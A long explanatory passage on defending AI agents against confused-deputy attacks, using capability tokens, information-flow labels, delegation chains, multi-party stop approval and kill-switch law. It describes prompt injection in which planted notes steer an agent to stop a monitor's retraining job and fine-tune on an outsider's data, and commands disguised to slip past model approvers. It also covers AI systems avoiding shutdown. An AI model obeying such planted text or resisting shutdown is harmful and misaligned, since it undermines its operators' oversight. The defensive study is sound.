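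Training models to obey these messages more reliably would make the sabotage easier, but if models were trained to ignore them, the website's owner would lose the only means of influencing an agent. Lee and colleagues describe the messages as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated channel through which a site could state rules that agents must follow. The agent's harness could then verify who sent an order and carry it out without consulting the model. A harness built for harmful purposes would not follow orders sent through the channel. Refusing that agent's requests at the server is a better defense because it works whether or not the agent cooperates, provided the server can identify those requests.

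## When the right caller makes the wrong request

Suppose the payments company fixes every weakness in how its services identify callers, so that nobody can forge a name, steal a token or inherit an old process ID. An outsider can still cause harm by getting an authorized program to make a harmful request. Engineers found this problem in an ordinary program decades before language models existed.

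### A compiler with two sources of authority

In the 1970s, the company Tymshare rented out time on shared computers. Its programs included a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened to the compiler, with inessential details changed.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its engineers made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, which also held BILL, the file of billing information. A user who had learned the name BILL gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because of the licence, the operating system let the compiler open BILL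 for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had permission to write to the file. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. If the compiler accepted only files in the user's own directory, users would lose a useful feature. If it rejected every file in SYSX, it would block people with a legitimate right to write there. If it rejected only BILL, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence.

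Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, but could not specify which to use. He calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between the two, so that a request to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

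*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Unix files work this way, because a program supplies only a file name and the kernel checks the program's account. Signals do too, since a harness that holds CAP_KILL ends a process without specifying that it is using that privilege.

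### An agent in the compiler's position

The access matrix gives the coding agent's harness no right to stop other jobs or start training. But the company may also want an agent to look after its training experiments, and that agent's harness would need some of these rights. Suppose its account is allowed to stop any experimental job and start fine-tuning jobs. A researcher asks the agent to read the notes on job 41 and stop the job if its error rate has risen. An outsider has added instructions to the notes, telling the reader to stop job 17, which is retraining the monitor, and to fine-tune a model on a file of examples the outsider supplies.

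If the model treats this text as part of its task, the harness sends the requests, and both services receive a valid credential from an authorized account. The harness is then in the same position as the compiler, because its authority comes from the company but an outsider chose the target.

The agent is harder to protect than the compiler. Tymshare's compiler just copied a file name into a request, so a user could corrupt only the target. A model's output depends on everything in its input, so the planted text can influence which job the harness stops, which operation it requests, and whether it makes a request at all.

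### A right that names its target

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants a right to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user supplies one for the file that will receive the debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching capability. A user who has no right to BILL cannot supply a capability for it. The compiler doesn't need to check file names because it no longer handles them.

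Open files on Unix come close to being capabilities. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show a small launcher program that opens the debugging file with its own limited rights and passes the open file to the compiler. A stop service could likewise open the kill file of one control group and pass the open file to a harness. Linux checks a file's ordinary permissions when a program opens it, so the harness could then kill the processes in that group even though its account has no right to open the file. A pidfd is similar but is not a capability, because the kernel still checks whether the sender's account may signal the process.

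Over a network, the usual substitute is a signed token. When the researcher makes her request, a small service outside the agent issues a token that permits only stopping job 41 and expires after ten minutes. The harness has to send the token with its request, and the job service refuses anything the token doesn't cover.

| Request | Account-based check | Token to stop job 41 within ten minutes |
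|---|---|---|
| The harness stops job 41 because its error rate has risen | allowed | allowed |
| The harness stops job 17, as the planted text directs | allowed | refused: wrong job |
| The harness starts fine-tuning on the outsider's file | allowed | refused: wrong operation |
| The harness stops job 41 the next day, after rereading the notes | allowed | refused: expired |
| The harness stops job 41 because the planted text gives a false error rate | allowed | allowed |
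| A tool process under another account stops job 41 | refused | refused, unless it has copied the token |

The account-based check refuses only the last request, and the token stops three more. The expiry time doesn't endanger a real emergency stop, because operators send their orders directly to the stop service.

A token's expiry time limits only when an action may begin. A token that expires after ten minutes could still start a fine-tuning job that runs for days. It should therefore also specify the base model, the hash of the training examples and the maximum computing time the job may use.

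The company loses most of this protection if the harness keeps a token for every job and a helper function picks whichever one fits the model's request. Miller and colleagues warn against the equivalent habit of trying every key on the ring to open a door. The token service should issue each token for a single task, and the harness should discard it afterwards.

The researcher's request also has to be translated into the right token. A language model could do this, but not consistently. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote access rules for the same functions several times, and the rules had an average similarity of only about 0.76, even with the model's randomness set to zero. The paper recommends writing the rules during development, when people can review them. For stopping and retraining,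 a form on which the researcher selects the job and the operation is even simpler.

### Taking rights back and keeping them from spreading

Critics have long argued that capabilities are too hard to control once a program has them. Miller and colleagues, who favour capabilities, answer two versions of this objection.

One objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them, because only the program that holds a capability can give it up. Miller and colleagues accept this but reply that the owner can still revoke the access. Suppose a program called Alice gives another program, Bob, temporary use of a third, Carol. Alice creates a forwarder that passes messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the control that switches the forwarder off. When Alice switches it off, Bob still has the capability but can no longer use it to reach Carol. Any program that received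 a copy from Bob loses access too. Redell described this method in 1974.

The second objection concerns confinement, which means preventing rights and information from spreading beyond a chosen group of programs. In 1984, Boebert described a system with secret and public memory. A public program writes its capability for public memory into that memory. A program with access to secrets may read public memory, so it can obtain the capability and use it to copy secrets there.

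The reply is that this works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. In most capability systems, the kernel or the language runtime keeps the two apart, so permission to read data from memory doesn't include permission to take capabilities from it. Programs in these systems can pass capabilities only to programs they can already reach, so if program A has no capability for program B, it can't give B a capability for C. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that controlling data and capabilities separately is enough for confinement.

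These replies don't cover the ten-minute token, which is itself data. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that both objections hold for capabilities that work like keys. They include SPKI, a type of signed certificate, in this group because its holder may give copies to anyone. If the researcher's token appeared in the model's input, the model could repeat it in a message to another agent. The harness should keep tokens out of the model's input, and the token service should bind each token to the harness's private key. For revocation, a gateway that holds the real credential can act as the forwarder.

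Hardy also warns that systems which add capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes suffer more from the combined disadvantages than they gain. He worked for the maker of KeyKOS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities, so he had a commercial reason to say so, but the risk is real here. If the job service accepts tokens but still honours the harness's account, the harness can get around a refused token by sending the same request without one. The account's general rights must therefore be removed when tokens are introduced.

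### A valid right used for the wrong reason

The token permits one wrongful request in the table, a request to stop job 41 because of a false error rate. Narrowing the token would not help, because the researcher wanted the agent to be able to stop that job.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that this gap is a general one. They define a program as free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every protected object, at least one of these conditions holds:

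1. Nothing the attacker does can change what the object finally contains.
2. The attacker could have written the same contents directly, using only the attacker's own rights.

Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies the target, as at Tymshare, but not those in which the deputy already holds the right and the attacker influences how it uses that right. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program copies a value that the attacker can edit into a protected record, much as a website might pass hostile text to its database. In another, the trusted program writes one of two fixed values to the record, depending on a yes-or-no setting that the attacker controls. The second example closely resembles the false error rate, because the planted text supplies only a reason to act, without a target or content.

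Rajani and colleagues also show that capabilities would prevent every such attack only if, roughly, trusted programs held no rights to the protected objects beyond those the attacker already has. They consider this restriction strong enough to make their small programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. An agent with only the rights of a stranger on the internet would be no more useful. Capabilities are still worth having because they limit the harm from a persuaded agent to one job and one operation.

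### Tracking where the reason came from

A complementary defence tracks data from its source to the request. Rajani and colleagues label every value with the least trusted source that could have influenced it, and block any write of a low-trust value to a protected object. They prove that this prevents every confused-deputy attack in their model if the labels capture all influences. A version with less overhead tracks only direct copying and misses the attack in the yes-or-no setting example.

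Microsoft researchers have built a similar mechanism for agents, called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it labels each message and tool result. When the planner combines data, the result takes the label of the least trusted part. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the check before each tool call as

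ℓ ⊑ π₀ and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here ℓ is the label of the text from which the model chose the call, ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, and π₀ and πᵢ are the policy's limits. For labels that record trust, ⊑ means "at least as trusted as". The check on ℓ would catch the false error rate, because the notes were in the model's input when it chose to stop job 41.

The check on the arguments matters too. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing, in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the correct calls in the correct order, but an attacker had put a different ID in the message and received the access instead. A rule requiring a trusted source for the ID would have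 prevented this, but it would also have refused the daughter's real ID if that had come in the same message.

The same difficulty affects the researcher's request. Once the notes enter the model's input, everything the model chooses afterwards is untrusted, so the check blocks the call to stop job 41 even when the job's error rate really has risen. FIDES prevents some of these mistakes by hiding untrusted results from the planning model, which can still pass them to another tool by variable name. This works for a task such as archiving the notes, which takes the same calls whatever they contain, but not for one where the notes determine what to do.

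For those tasks, FIDES can have a second model, which has no tools, read the hidden text and answer in a fixed format. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", planted text can no longer introduce job 17 or a file of examples, but it can still change the answer. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this problem more generally with the question of whether a draft is approved for release. A one-word answer carries little information but can cause confidential data to leave the company, so the system also has to check that the source has the authority to answer. For job 41, the agent should take the error rate from the training service's own measurements, not from notes that many people can edit.

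Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all of these attacks. With the policy checks off, some attacks succeeded against it and against every other planner tested. With GPT-4o and enforced policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner, and with o1 it completed 16% more. With the checks off, its extra components reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Both models date from 2024, so the effects on task completion may differ with current ones.

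A strict version of this rule would block every stop the monitor requests, because the monitor reads logs full of untrusted text and all its requests depend on that text. Rajani and colleagues deal with a similar case through endorsement, in which a programmer marks code where outside influence is intentional. Their example is the compiler's billing code, since a user who submits a larger program should get a larger bill. The company can endorse the monitor's requests to pause a job in the same way. Planted text could then cause a false pause, which delays the job. It could also keep the monitor from raising an alarm, and a check on requests cannot detect this because there is no request to check.

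### Mandatory rules for several agents

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a system that applies fixed rules to the flow of information among agents and tools. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set needed for the user's request. If T(q) is that set for a request q, an action a is an escalation when

a ∉ T(q)

Sending a message to another agent counts as an action. Usually nobody can list T(q) in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with general rules. The work assumes that agents exceed their privileges only in response to hostile input, so it does not cover honest mistakes or models that act against their operators unprompted.

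The definition covers a version of the confused deputy that requires two agents. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside developer in a system that also has a trusted agent for the door locks. The search agent cannot operate the locks, but it can message the lock agent, which unlocks the front door on request. Even a trustworthy search agent from an honest developer might pass on the same request after reading a web page planted by an attacker.

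In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it takes, how sensitive that action is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. Agents and reference databases have similar labels. As a task proceeds, SEAgent records the flow of information between agents, tools and databases in a graph, which it checks against its rules before a tool runs. One rule denies any path, even an indirect one, from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low". Under that rule, the door stays locked even when a trusted agent makes the final call, because the graph still contains the path from the search agent to the lock.

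These rules are mandatory, like those of SELinux, whose format they follow. But unlike SELinux, SEAgent allows anything its rules don't mention. A company that used SEAgent to guard a stop or training service should add a final rule that denies everything else. It should also remove the option that lets a user permanently allow a flagged pattern with one click.

The table compares SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates each tool. "Poisoned database" refers to text planted in a reference database that the agent consults.

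| Measure | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% when the text reached its planner | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with one tool | – | 5.26% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with two tools | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with three or more tools | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |
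| Average time, tasks with three or more tools | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

The zeros depend heavily on the labels. The rules deny paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tools, and the attacks in these benchmarks follow such paths, so with correct labels the rules should stop all of them. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and then corrected them by hand. They tested the two-agent attack only as a case study, because no large benchmark for it existed.

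SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also allow the kind of attack the rule was meant to block.

Checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, but the memory component adds more delay. SEAgent clears each agent's context between requests so that planted text cannot carry over to a later request. It then restores only the relevant entries, with their origins. With this component on, tasks with one tool took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83, and average accuracy across all tasks was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. In longer conversations among several agents, it cut the text the models processed by about a third or more.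 Those runs used no labels or enforced rules, so they provide no evidence about false alarms among cooperating agents.

### Recording who delegated the task

When one agent hands work to another, the service that carries it out may receive only the last caller's identity. Suppose the experiment agent passes the researcher's request to stop job 41 to a sub-agent, which calls the job service with its own credentials. The service can't check whether the researcher had the right to stop the job. A junior employee could therefore use the agents to do things she isn't allowed to do directly, and the log would record only the sub-agent.

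A delegation token restores the missing names. The researcher signs a statement that the experiment agent may stop job 41 for her, and the experiment agent signs a further statement naming the sub-agent. The job service verifies each signature and allows only

R(researcher) ∩ R(agent) ∩ R(sub-agent) ∩ L

where R is the set of actions each may take and L is the set of actions that the token permits. The service can also refuse the whole chain if the researcher withdraws her request or leaves the company.

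Zhou and Zhang describe several designs of this kind. One uses Macaroons, tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen. The service computes a code t₀ from a secret key and the token's identifier, using a function that nobody can reverse. To add a restriction c, such as "job 41 only", the holder computes

t₁ = MAC(t₀, c)

where MAC is a keyed hash that uses t₀ as its key. The holder passes on t₁ and the text of c, but not t₀. The recipient can add restrictions in the same way but can't remove c, because that would require t₀. The service knows the secret key, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check the result. This limits what the recipient can do, but it doesn't show who added each restriction. For that, the chain still needs signatures.

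A complete chain shows who passed authority to whom, but not why the last agent used it. If the sub-agent reads the planted notes and stops job 41, every signature is still valid and the log lists the researcher as the source of the request. Investigators should therefore check where the agent's data came from before they blame her.

Separate tokens can also add up to more than the researcher intended. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, but an agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two. Similarly, two sub-agents that each hold a token for one fine-tuning run could start two runs when the researcher wanted one. To prevent this, the training service has to keep a single count for the researcher's original grant, and check that count and reserve a run in one indivisible step before starting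 it.

If a request times out, the run may or may not have started, so the service should keep the reservation until it can confirm which. An identifier that stays the same across attempts lets the service recognise a retry. But a model may respond to a timeout by rewording the request or trying a different tool, so the harness's ordinary code should assign the identifier when the researcher's task begins.

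## Who should be able to stop, resume and modify an agent

A delegation token can prove that a researcher allowed an agent to stop job 41. The company still has to decide whether she should have that right, and whether one person's order is enough. The access matrix lets any one operator stop or resume the coding agent, but editing the permission list takes two operators, and only an approved training run can change the weights. The rules differ because mistakes in some of these operations do much more harm than mistakes in others.

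### The cost of each mistake

Requiring more approvers makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful refusals more common, so the right number depends on which mistake does more harm. If someone wrongly stops the coding agent, the company usually notices at once, resumes it and loses an afternoon's work. If nobody can stop the agent when necessary, it may go on deleting payment records that the company cannot restore. Wrongly refusing a change to the weights delays a new model by a day or so, but wrongly approving one can put a harmful model into service for weeks before anyone notices.

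| Operation | Cost of wrongly allowing it | Cost of wrongly refusing it | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | lost time | harm continues | one operator, or the monitor |
| End the agent's processes | lost work, perhaps a half-finished change | little, if the agent is already paused | one operator |
| Resume after an alarm | the harm starts again | lost time | two people |
| Tighten oversight | some legitimate work fails | harm may go unnoticed | one operator |
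| Loosen oversight | later harm may go unnoticed | inconvenience | two people |
| Change the weights | a harmful model enters service | a delayed release | three people |

Requiring two approvers to resume an agent after an alarm refines the access matrix, which lets one operator resume it whatever the reason for the stop. The team whose work was interrupted will want to restart quickly, so at least one of the two approvers should come from outside that team. The table also sets different requirements for edits that tighten oversight and edits that loosen it, so the service must be able to tell them apart. For example, a new rule that forbids a command clearly tightens oversight. If the service can't classify an edit, it should apply the stricter requirements.

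*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez, describes a case that shows why access to change safety controls should be restricted more tightly than access to stop a system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The shutdown was obvious immediately, but without it the tampering might have gone unnoticed until the plant needed those controllers.

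Several organisations may control parts of the same agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the software's vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the button. Each party can have its own button, which stops the part it controls without the others' approval. The agent resumes only when everyone who stopped it agrees. Maintenance workers use a similar rule when each puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch. Under this rule, one absent or stubborn party could keep the agent stopped forever, so a larger group should be able to override that party's stop.

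### When a stop does harm

The argument for an easy stop assumes that stopping is fairly safe. Even an escalator's emergency button can injure riders, because it stops the steps abruptly. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons for fear that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it.

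A chemical reactor may hold material under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and cutting the power can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a fixed order. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one.

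Stopping an agent halfway through converting a payments database can do harm. Even freezing its processes may keep the database locked while customers try to pay. IT Brew points out that shutting down a model could also disrupt critical services that depend on it.

Requiring extra approvers protects against a wrongful stop, but it doesn't make an abrupt stop safer. Killing an agent partway through a database update can damage the database no matter how many people approved the stop. For an agent that does such updates, one operator should be able to start clean-up code that finishes or reverses the current step, with an immediate kill available if the clean-up fails or takes too long.

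### How many approvers

Under a k-of-n rule, an operation goes ahead when at least k of n designated people approve it. Suppose that five people hold keys and that, in a given month, each has a probability p = 0.02 of losing control of their key to an attacker. When the company needs an operation, each has a probability q = 0.1 of being unavailable. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker controls enough keys is

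P(misuse) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The chance that too few people are available is

P(unusable) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − q)ⁱ qⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

Under a one-of-five rule, an attacker can misuse the operation if any of the five keys is compromised, so the chance of misuse is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The operation is unusable only if all five people are unavailable, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. The table gives both probabilities for each value of k.

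| Approvals required | Chance of misuse | Chance that the operation is unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Three-of-five suits a change of weights. The company can usually wait a day for a third approver, so the 0.86% costs it little.

The case for letting one person stop an agent is weaker than the earlier argument suggests. Requiring two approvers instead of one reduces the chance of misuse by 9.2 percentage points and raises the chance of an unusable stop by only 0.045 points. If there is one emergency a month and attackers use every key they steal, letting any one of five keyholders stop the agent is better only when a failed stop does at least 205 times as much harm as a false one. The required ratio is higher if emergencies are rarer. An agent that could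 destroy a payments database probably meets this threshold if a false stop would lose only an afternoon. An agent that watches the network for intruders may not, because an attacker could stop it to begin a break-in.

But the calculation leaves out the time it takes to find a second approver, during which the agent keeps running. It also treats everyone available as willing to act. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. If each key holder is as likely to hesitate as to act, a stop that needs one of five key holders fails about 3% of the time, and a stop that needs three of five fails half the time.

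A compromise is to let one operator pause the agent immediately and require a second to confirm the pause within an hour. If nobody confirms it, the service should alert more people and keep the agent paused, because an automatic restart would let an attacker undo the pause by delaying the second operator.

Permission to run can also expire unless someone renews it. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends time-limited credentials for this reason. Every failed renewal stops the agent. With daily renewals, requiring approval from three of five operators would cause about three unnecessary stops a year, while requiring approval from any one of them would cause almost none. One operator should therefore be enough for routine renewals, but two should be required after an alarm.

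However many approvals are required, the service has to count different people, not just different keys, and exclude whoever made the request. Each key holder should also keep their key off the machine that checks it, as the Unfireable Safety Kernel's design requires of its operator.

### Approvers that fail together

The table's very small probabilities hold only if the risks to each key holder are independent. Suppose a tenth of each holder's risk comes from a single cause that would compromise all five keys at once, such as a flaw in the software that stores them. The chance of misuse under three-of-five then rises from 0.008% to about 0.2%. Availability also suffers if all five people sign in through one service, because a single outage could lock them all out.

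If the approvers are copies of one model, their failures may not be independent at all. Planted text that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others, since they have the same weights and read the same request. In the extreme case, where all five always fail together, three-of-five protects no better than a single approver, and the chance of misuse is 2%, more than 250 times the figure in the table.

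Using models from different developers helps, but the models can still make the same mistake. Perez had models from two rival laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. He then deliberately chose 24 of the harder incidents on which both models agreed, re-examined them, and changed the classification of five. The sample is too small and selective to give a general error rate, but it shows that agreement between two models is weak evidence in difficult cases.

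Jing (2026) reports a larger test in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. Three models, all instructed to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, each judged 150 cases five times. In 59 of these cases, a forbidden command had been worded to get past a simple filter. By majority of its five answers, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of the 59, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all of them. The first two together blocked at most nine different attacks, so even a rule requiring all three models to approve would have let through at least 50 (85%).

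That figure is high partly because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would confirm its own request. A person answering those requests would have blocked some of the commands, but the assumption is reasonable if one agent answers another's requests.

The models were also inconsistent. With randomness set to zero, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. So an agent that can resubmit a refused request may eventually get a different answer. The approval service should record each refusal and require a person to reopen the request.

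### Separating the roles

Jing mainly proposes separating the duties of proposing, approving, executing and reviewing an action. A planner drafts the action. A policy gate, made of ordinary code and 17 rules, allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor later reviews the record. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact bytes that the gate examined. The design assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, so the agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the record.

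The benchmark has 313 cases, including legitimate tasks, openly dangerous commands, disguised attacks, misuse of approvals and deliberate faults. Jing ran it on eight versions of the system, from direct execution to the full design inside an operating-system sandbox. The table covers the 117 disguised attacks that could run and the 54 legitimate tasks.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked |
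|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without the sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Even with the roles separated, nearly a third of the attacks got past the gate because it misclassified the effects of their commands. The sandbox blocked most of these attacks without interpreting the commands. It also caused all six refusals of legitimate tasks, because it blocked changes to some locations that the gate allowed. Giving both the same list of permitted locations should prevent many of these refusals.

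Checking the exact bytes had no effect on the disguised attacks, which the gate had already approved in their final form. But when an attacker altered an action after approval or misused the approval, the check raised blocked attempts from 19 to 28 out of 31. An earlier version of the system also accepted some approvals more than once.

The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had predicted that five other attacks would succeed, so the similar rates are weak evidence that it is accurate. One of the attacks that worked on the real sandbox deleted a file outside the permitted area. Jing, the study's only author, designed both the system and the benchmark and tested them on one Windows machine.

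Jing found four faults by running the benchmark and none by reviewing the design. One fault made two kinds of request fail every time, but in the summary figures these failures looked like extra strictness. In a separate test, 31% of entries were lost when eight processes wrote to the record at the same time. Adding a lock stopped the losses. A company that counts approvals from such a record should test it with several processes writing at once, because a missing entry could hide who approved a change.

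The benchmark leaves out cooperation between agents. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, but agents can approve theirs by passing them through one another. People should therefore give the required approvals for resuming an agent or changing its weights. A model can still help by checking a request and adding a reason to refuse it.

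### Letting the agent stop itself

A coding agent sometimes has a good reason to stop, such as discovering that what it took for a test database contains live customer records. The harness can always exit, so the practical question is whether to give the model a tool that stops the agent properly.

A tool that lets an agent stop itself would send a request to the stop service, using a token that covers only the agent's own job and any sub-agents it has started. The service would freeze their processes, prevent an automatic restart and tell an operator why the agent stopped. The agent should not have permission to resume. Freezing also preserves evidence, so an agent that had done something wrong could not use the tool to erase its working memory before anyone looked.

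Planted text could lead the model to call its stop tool, but the same text could already lead it to declare the task finished. The tool therefore adds little risk for an agent that repairs tests. The risk is greater for a monitor, because stopping it ends oversight of other agents. If a monitor stops itself, the service should also pause the agents it watches. Operators need an external stop in both cases, because the tool works only when the model calls it.

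### An agent that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) goes much further and considers making shutdown an AI system's main goal. The proposal responds to an old concern that a system with almost any other goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. In computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Developers who plan to shut down a system once it becomes dangerously powerful may find that it can already stop them.

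Conitzer's system would have its own shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its secondary goal. If it were too weak to reach its shutdown button, its best option would be to do the work. If it became powerful enough to reach the button, it would press it, so shutdown would happen automatically at a certain level of ability.

The system would run in an inner sandbox, with the shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger outer sandbox around both. Designers would make the inner sandbox weak enough that any ability that worried them would also let the system reach the button. If they were worried about unrestricted web access, for instance, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down after a single visit. For manipulation, they could let the system reach the button by solving puzzles about people's beliefs and intentions that are easier than manipulating a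 real person.

Conitzer sets out an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous systems. For every dangerous set of abilities c, it assumes that:

1. A weaker set a is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers will test a system with abilities b, where a < b < c, before they try anything stronger.
3. That system will press the button immediately.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

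If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a system with abilities c. Conitzer describes the assumptions as rather strong and uses the proof mainly to show what could go wrong.

The first assumption fails if designers overlook a dangerous ability, and the second if abilities increase in a large jump. The third requires training to produce the intended goal. A system that also learned to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the work, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way. It might also create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Conitzer suggests giving the system the specific goal of pressing the button to shut itself down, quickly and with little effect on anything else, but acknowledges that such goals are hard to specify.

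The fourth assumption is about people. Developers whose system keeps shutting down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and competition may push them to accept more risk each time. Perez says that no engineer can guarantee this assumption. A k-of-n rule could make the assumption more credible if restarting the system or strengthening the inner sandbox required approval from people outside the development team, but someone would also have to prevent the developers from changing the rule.

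One practical objection is that the system might waste time trying to escape, although Conitzer expects that developers could set its goals so that it soon gave up. A more serious objection is that people might depend on a system for years before it finds a way to shut itself down. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

The paper reports no experiments. Operators can already stop the coding agent from outside, and Conitzer's design would give the agent a reason to break out of a sandbox that also protects the company's other systems. A simple stop tool offers much of the benefit without creating that incentive. The case for the design is stronger with a future system that might be able to defeat every external stop.

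### What the law requires

Once Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act applies, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to let human overseers interrupt those systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that a system should have built-in constraints it cannot override. The coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, a category that includes uses such as hiring and credit decisions.

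As Perez points out, the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, so the organisation itself judges whether its own use must stop. Public authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall in some circumstances, but the Act gives them no power over the stop button.

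Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to a subcommittee, and Congress had not enacted it by 4 October. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the means to stop a model's output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After certain serious incidents defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. As with a one-person stop, action would come first and review afterwards. According to IT Brew, a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

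Perez examined how common such requirements are in forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He counted binding provisions that gave someone the power to order a halt, required someone to carry one out, or required developers to make one possible. The halt could apply to a system's operation or to a service, but suspending a single user didn't count. Seven of the forty had such a provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

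Perez's count of seven of forty depends on his own reading of the texts and on how he divided them. Thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots. They address much the same problem and none contains a binding stop requirement, so counting them as one would change the result to seven of 28. At least ten others, such as NIST's guidance, are voluntary and so could not contain a binding requirement. The definition is also broad in places. California's law qualifies because it requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-generated content, even though the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation.

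Perez's study of incidents found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, though a database of reported harms leaves out many successful stops. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal authority, but for agentic systems and physical harm it was usually the technical means to stop the system. A law that only names someone to order a stop would therefore be of little use for many agents.

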